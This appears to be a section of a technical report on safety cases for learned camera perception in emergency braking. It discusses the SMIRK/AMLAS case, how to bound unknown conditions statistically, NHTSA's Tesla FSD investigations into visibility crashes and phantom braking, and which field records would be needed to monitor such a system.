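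Few complete safety cases for learned perception are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a pedestrian emergency braking system, published along with the system's software and data. In SMIRK, a radar detects objects and a network uses the camera image to classify each one as a pedestrian or not. A second check, called the safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data. The system runs only in a simulator, on rural roads within a deliberately minimal ODD.

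The case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring learned components. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and together the stages require 34 artefacts, such as the data requirements, training log and test results. Borg and colleagues remark that even a minimal ODD led to a large safety case.

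Their hazard analysis has the same two sides as the braking example. A missed pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking is less severe, but the driver has no chance to counteract it. For objects less than 4 seconds from collision, the requirements include:

- a miss rate of at most 7 per cent within 50 metres
- at most 0.1 per cent false positives per image within 80 metres
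- in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, no pedestrian missed in more than one image
- pedestrian positions within 50 centimetres of the truth, up to 80 metres away

The requirement on sequences is the most useful for a depth specification because it accounts for repeated errors. If misses were independent, a 7 per cent miss rate would leave about 4 per cent of sequences with two or more misses, four times the permitted share. Meeting the requirement would mean reducing the miss rate to about 3.3 per cent, or to 1 per cent if the network missed a pedestrian in either all five images or none. The per-image limit alone is therefore too weak, by an amount that depends on the correlation between misses.

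SMIRK's case documents much more of the development than the argument in the previous table, including formal reviews of the requirements and data specification, but its targets have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues adapted them from an earlier pedestrian-detection study and took the 93 per cent accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance, so the targets are not linked to a tolerable collision rate. They also warn that simulated training data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples, which are objects other than pedestrians. Evidence on needless braking depends on these examples. The case is a good model for organising evidence, but its test results do not transfer to a real camera, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

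### Unknown conditions

The term $\pi_u p_u$ is the most disputed part of the sum. One objection is that nobody can measure how often an unidentified condition occurs, so any figure for it is made up.

A random sample of real driving partly addresses this, because it contains unknown conditions in their natural proportion, whether or not anyone recognises them. If developers draw 2,995 independent approaches from ordinary traffic and see no late braking, they have bounded the whole sum, including the unknown term. Track tests and simulations cannot provide this bound, because they contain only the conditions that someone chose.

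The bound applies to the average, though. A condition that occurs on 1 in 10,000 approaches and always causes late braking has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. It adds only 0.0001 to the overall rate of late braking, so the claim would still be true. But a fleet that makes 10 million approaches a year would brake too late about 1,000 times because of this condition.

Another estimate comes from the Good–Turing rule, under which the probability that the next trial contains a new condition is roughly the number of conditions seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 3,000 approaches contain 12 such conditions, about 0.4 per cent of further approaches will bring a new one. With 0.00033 left in the budget, the estimator can fail on at most about 8 per cent of those approaches without exceeding it.

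This estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the conditions. "Wet road" may appear hundreds of times, but "wet road, low sun, silver car" only once. Engineers also cannot count a condition that their labels do not record. Betschinske and colleagues report that more data may never achieve full coverage if the collection method is inadequate, and they think it is probably impossible to describe every real-world influence completely.

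Other researchers try to shrink the unknown term by searching for failures. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a language model running on a laptop to write unusual scenarios for autonomous systems. A second model critiques each scenario, a simulator runs it, and the results guide the next attempt. Such a search can reveal an unknown condition but can't show how often it occurs, because the search deliberately favours rare cases. For the results to apply to a depth estimator, the simulated images would also have to cause the same errors as real ones.

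No method covers conditions that do not exist yet. For example, a sample recorded before electric scooters became common could not have bounded the errors they cause. The usual reply is that the claim holds only for traffic like that in the sample, and that ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release to detect when traffic no longer resembles the sample.

Omitting the unknown term from the sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, the least defensible value. Some engineers would still rather leave it out and discuss it in words, because assigning a number can imply knowledge that nobody has. Herd and colleagues observe that industrial safety cases already combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

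It is better to state the remaining 0.00033 in the safety case as an assumption that field data can refute. This assumption allows 330 late brakings outside the listed conditions per million approaches. To test it, the vehicle maker has to record late brakings, investigate the conditions in which they occurred, and decide before release what it will do if there are more than the assumption allows.

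## Camera-only driving systems on public roads

Two US investigations of Tesla provide the most detailed public field data on driving without radar or lidar. They offer evidence about camera-only perception and about the run-time monitor that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor. They do not test a monocular depth estimator, because Tesla's cars carry several cameras, which lets the software compare overlapping views as well as successive frames, and the company does not publish its internal depth estimates.

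### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

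On 18 March 2026 NHTSA raised the evaluation to an engineering analysis, often the final stage before a recall. The estimated number of vehicles grew from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The alleged defect also changed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described it as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's document of the same title (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, describes it as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla introduced that system, a run-time monitor, when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

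In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the monitor therefore failed together, leaving only the driver to prevent a crash. A driver who takes a second to react cannot use an alert that late, so a monitor's specification needs a minimum warning time.

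Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA has concerns about the updated monitor as well as the original. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after.

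### Crashes missing from the count

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD engaged in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla had similar trouble in a separate investigation of traffic violations, where its keyword searches returned many irrelevant records, so staff had to read them one by one. They were reading about 300 a day and had 8,313 left, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla buys time on FSD probe* (2026).

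The most severe crashes may be the most likely to be missing from crash data. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers point out that Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's data link.

NHTSA's definition for this investigation includes only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare or airborne dust. The agency notes that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness, so the nine crashes don't measure how FSD performs at night or in ordinary rain.

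### "Radar Saves Us" and the case for cameras alone

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers much of what a statement of operating limits would contain:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the accuracy of relative speed in the same four conditions
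- the time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its recognition, and from there to an alert
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, with its thresholds

NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may take longer to notice a real one.

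The fourth request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only sensing, and has asked for the related correspondence, tests and data. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as targeting the decision to remove radar. That is plausible, but the document's contents are not public and cannot be established from its title.

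Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, arguing that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio and that people drive with their eyes. The first argument has some merit, because a radar that registers a bridge or a sign as an obstacle can make the combined system worse if the software cannot determine which sensor is correct. But Musk also reportedly conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, and said that no satisfactory radar was available. The source for this message is weak, as it is 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's article.

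The comparison with human eyes shows at most that cameras can be enough when the view is clear. People also slow down when they can't see, but NHTSA found that one system often did not recognise that its view had deteriorated.

In April 2025 Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. This might work where image processing discards detail that the sensor has recorded. It cannot recover detail lost because fog or dust scattered the light before it reached the lens, or because the sensor was saturated. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for a list of the cars that have the feature.

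Radar would not necessarily have prevented all nine crashes either. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, so a radar might have kept track of the lost vehicles ahead, but it would still have had difficulty with pedestrians and stopped cars. A direct test would compare the same software with and without radar in the same fog. The agency asked for something close to this when it requested Tesla's validation in reduced visibility before and after the 2021 change.

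Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still open. In December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or a closure, and it was unclear whether Tesla had answered in full.

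### Braking for nothing

The second investigation concerned the opposite error. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD reported that the car suddenly lost 10 to 20 miles per hour (4.5 to 9 m/s) at highway speed with nothing in front of it. Automatic emergency braking was not involved. Underestimating the distance to an object can cause such a slowdown, as can detecting an object that does not exist, and a driver's complaint is not enough to tell which happened.

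NHTSA closed its investigation into Tesla's phantom braking on 29 June 2026. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), the agency cited Tesla's software updates of early 2022, the decline in incidents and the low hazard. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) adds that the cars generally stayed in their lanes and created no significant risk of a rear-end collision.

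A short calculation supports the last reason. If the driver behind reacts after one second, slowing by 9 m/s shortens the gap by 9 metres, less than half as much as a needless emergency stop from 20 m/s would.

The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 25,900 incidents with no crash or injury. If the incidents were independent and the agency learned of every crash, the zero-failure bound puts the probability of a crash below about 1 in 8,600 per incident, with 95 per cent confidence. Developers need such a probability to convert a limit on collisions into a limit on needless braking, but this figure applies only to slowdowns like these, not to emergency stops.

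Complaints are a poor guide to how often the braking occurred. Of the incidents, 1,182 came from complaints to the agency and 25,731 from the manufacturer. With a third category, the entries add up to more than the total, presumably because some incidents appear twice. Complaints rose after Tesla removed radar in 2021, possibly because radar had prevented needless braking, but they also rose after a recall that year, when more owners had heard of the problem. The later decline in complaints is better evidence that braking became less frequent, because it followed a software change and continued for years, although owners may also have stopped bothering to report.

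Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they have nothing to notice when a monitor fails to detect fog and the road happens to be clear of obstacles. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) accordingly lists no owner complaints behind the visibility analysis. An agency that relied on complaints would learn mostly about unnecessary braking, which is the less dangerous error.

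The two errors may also be linked, since requiring more evidence before the software brakes for a blurred shape will reduce false braking but cause it to miss more real obstacles. NHTSA has asked Tesla which trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. There is no public evidence that the 2022 updates contributed to any of the nine crashes.

### From nine crashes to a rate

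The visibility investigation shows that glare, fog and dust occur in ordinary use of a camera-only system, that the monitor can fail to detect them, and that people have been hurt in crashes under these conditions. One well-documented crash is enough to move a condition from unknown to known under ISO 21448, but it does not show how likely the system is to fail in that condition.

Calculating a crash rate means dividing the nine crashes by the distance driven in severe glare, fog or dust. If FSD covered 5 billion kilometres in the period (an invented figure) and 0.2 per cent of that was in those conditions, the rate was 0.9 crashes per million kilometres. At 2 per cent, it was 0.09. Chance adds uncertainty, as a count of nine is compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17. Any unreported crashes would raise all of these figures.

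NHTSA has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode and vehicle model since July 2024, but not for each visibility condition. Even a complete answer would therefore give a crash rate for FSD as a whole but not for FSD in fog. Judging whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog would also require the human crash rate in similar fog.

The findings also do not identify depth error as the cause. A vehicle ahead can disappear from the software's list of objects because the network did not recognise it, or because its estimated distance jumped from 40 to 55 metres and the tracking software treated it as a different object. If the image was completely white, no depth model could have helped. The public documents do not distinguish between these cases.

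Outsiders can check little about how camera-only driving systems perform on public roads. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths, using federal records that are partly redacted. After a Tesla hit a police car in California in October 2026, the main evidence that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on was the driver's statement.

### Records that field monitoring needs

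For a depth estimator in a braking function, the field monitoring under ISO 21448 would need these records to close the gaps above:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Distance driven and approaches to stopped vehicles, by visibility, light and driving mode | How often does the system fail in each condition? |
| A random sample of approaches, including uneventful ones | Which failures go unnoticed because nothing happened? |
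| Estimated distance and closing speed over the last ten seconds, with video | Was it detection, depth or the braking decision? |
| Times of the first obscured image, the alarm, the alert and the driver's response | Did the monitor miss the condition or warn too late? |
| Software version, camera type and calibration | Which system does the result apply to? |
| Cars that suddenly stop sending data | How many severe crashes are missing? |

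The third row also requires the true distance, which a camera-only car does not measure. If the obstacle is stationary, engineers can reconstruct this distance afterwards. Suppose the estimator reported 55 metres, the driver braked, and the car stopped after another 36 metres, 4 metres short of the obstacle. The true distance was then 40 metres, and the ratio of estimated to true distance was 1.38. A 25 per cent error in the 4-metre gap would change the reconstructed distance by only 1 metre.

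The same method exposes late detections. If the software first detects the obstacle at 15 metres, the wheel sensors can show that the car drove the preceding 25 metres towards it without detecting it. If the software never detects an obstacle, the manufacturer has to find it in the video. Wheel sensors are not enough when the obstacle is a moving vehicle, so the manufacturer would need some cars with a radar or lidar as a reference.

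Recording only crashes would leave out most failures, because attentive drivers keep many of them from causing a crash. A car can also save data whenever the driver brakes hard while the software reports a clear road. Such triggers find failures efficiently, but estimating how often failures occur also requires a random sample.

Crash recorders will supply part of the data, but NHTSA (2026) delayed its requirement for more pre-crash data by a year and will phase it in over four years.

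Results also have to be kept separate for each software version. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15, which has a new vision encoder. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The release notes do not give the distance driven or the weather conditions for that figure. Drivers' attention also affects the number of interventions, and according to the same notes, version 15 monitors drivers less strictly in the higher-speed driving profiles.
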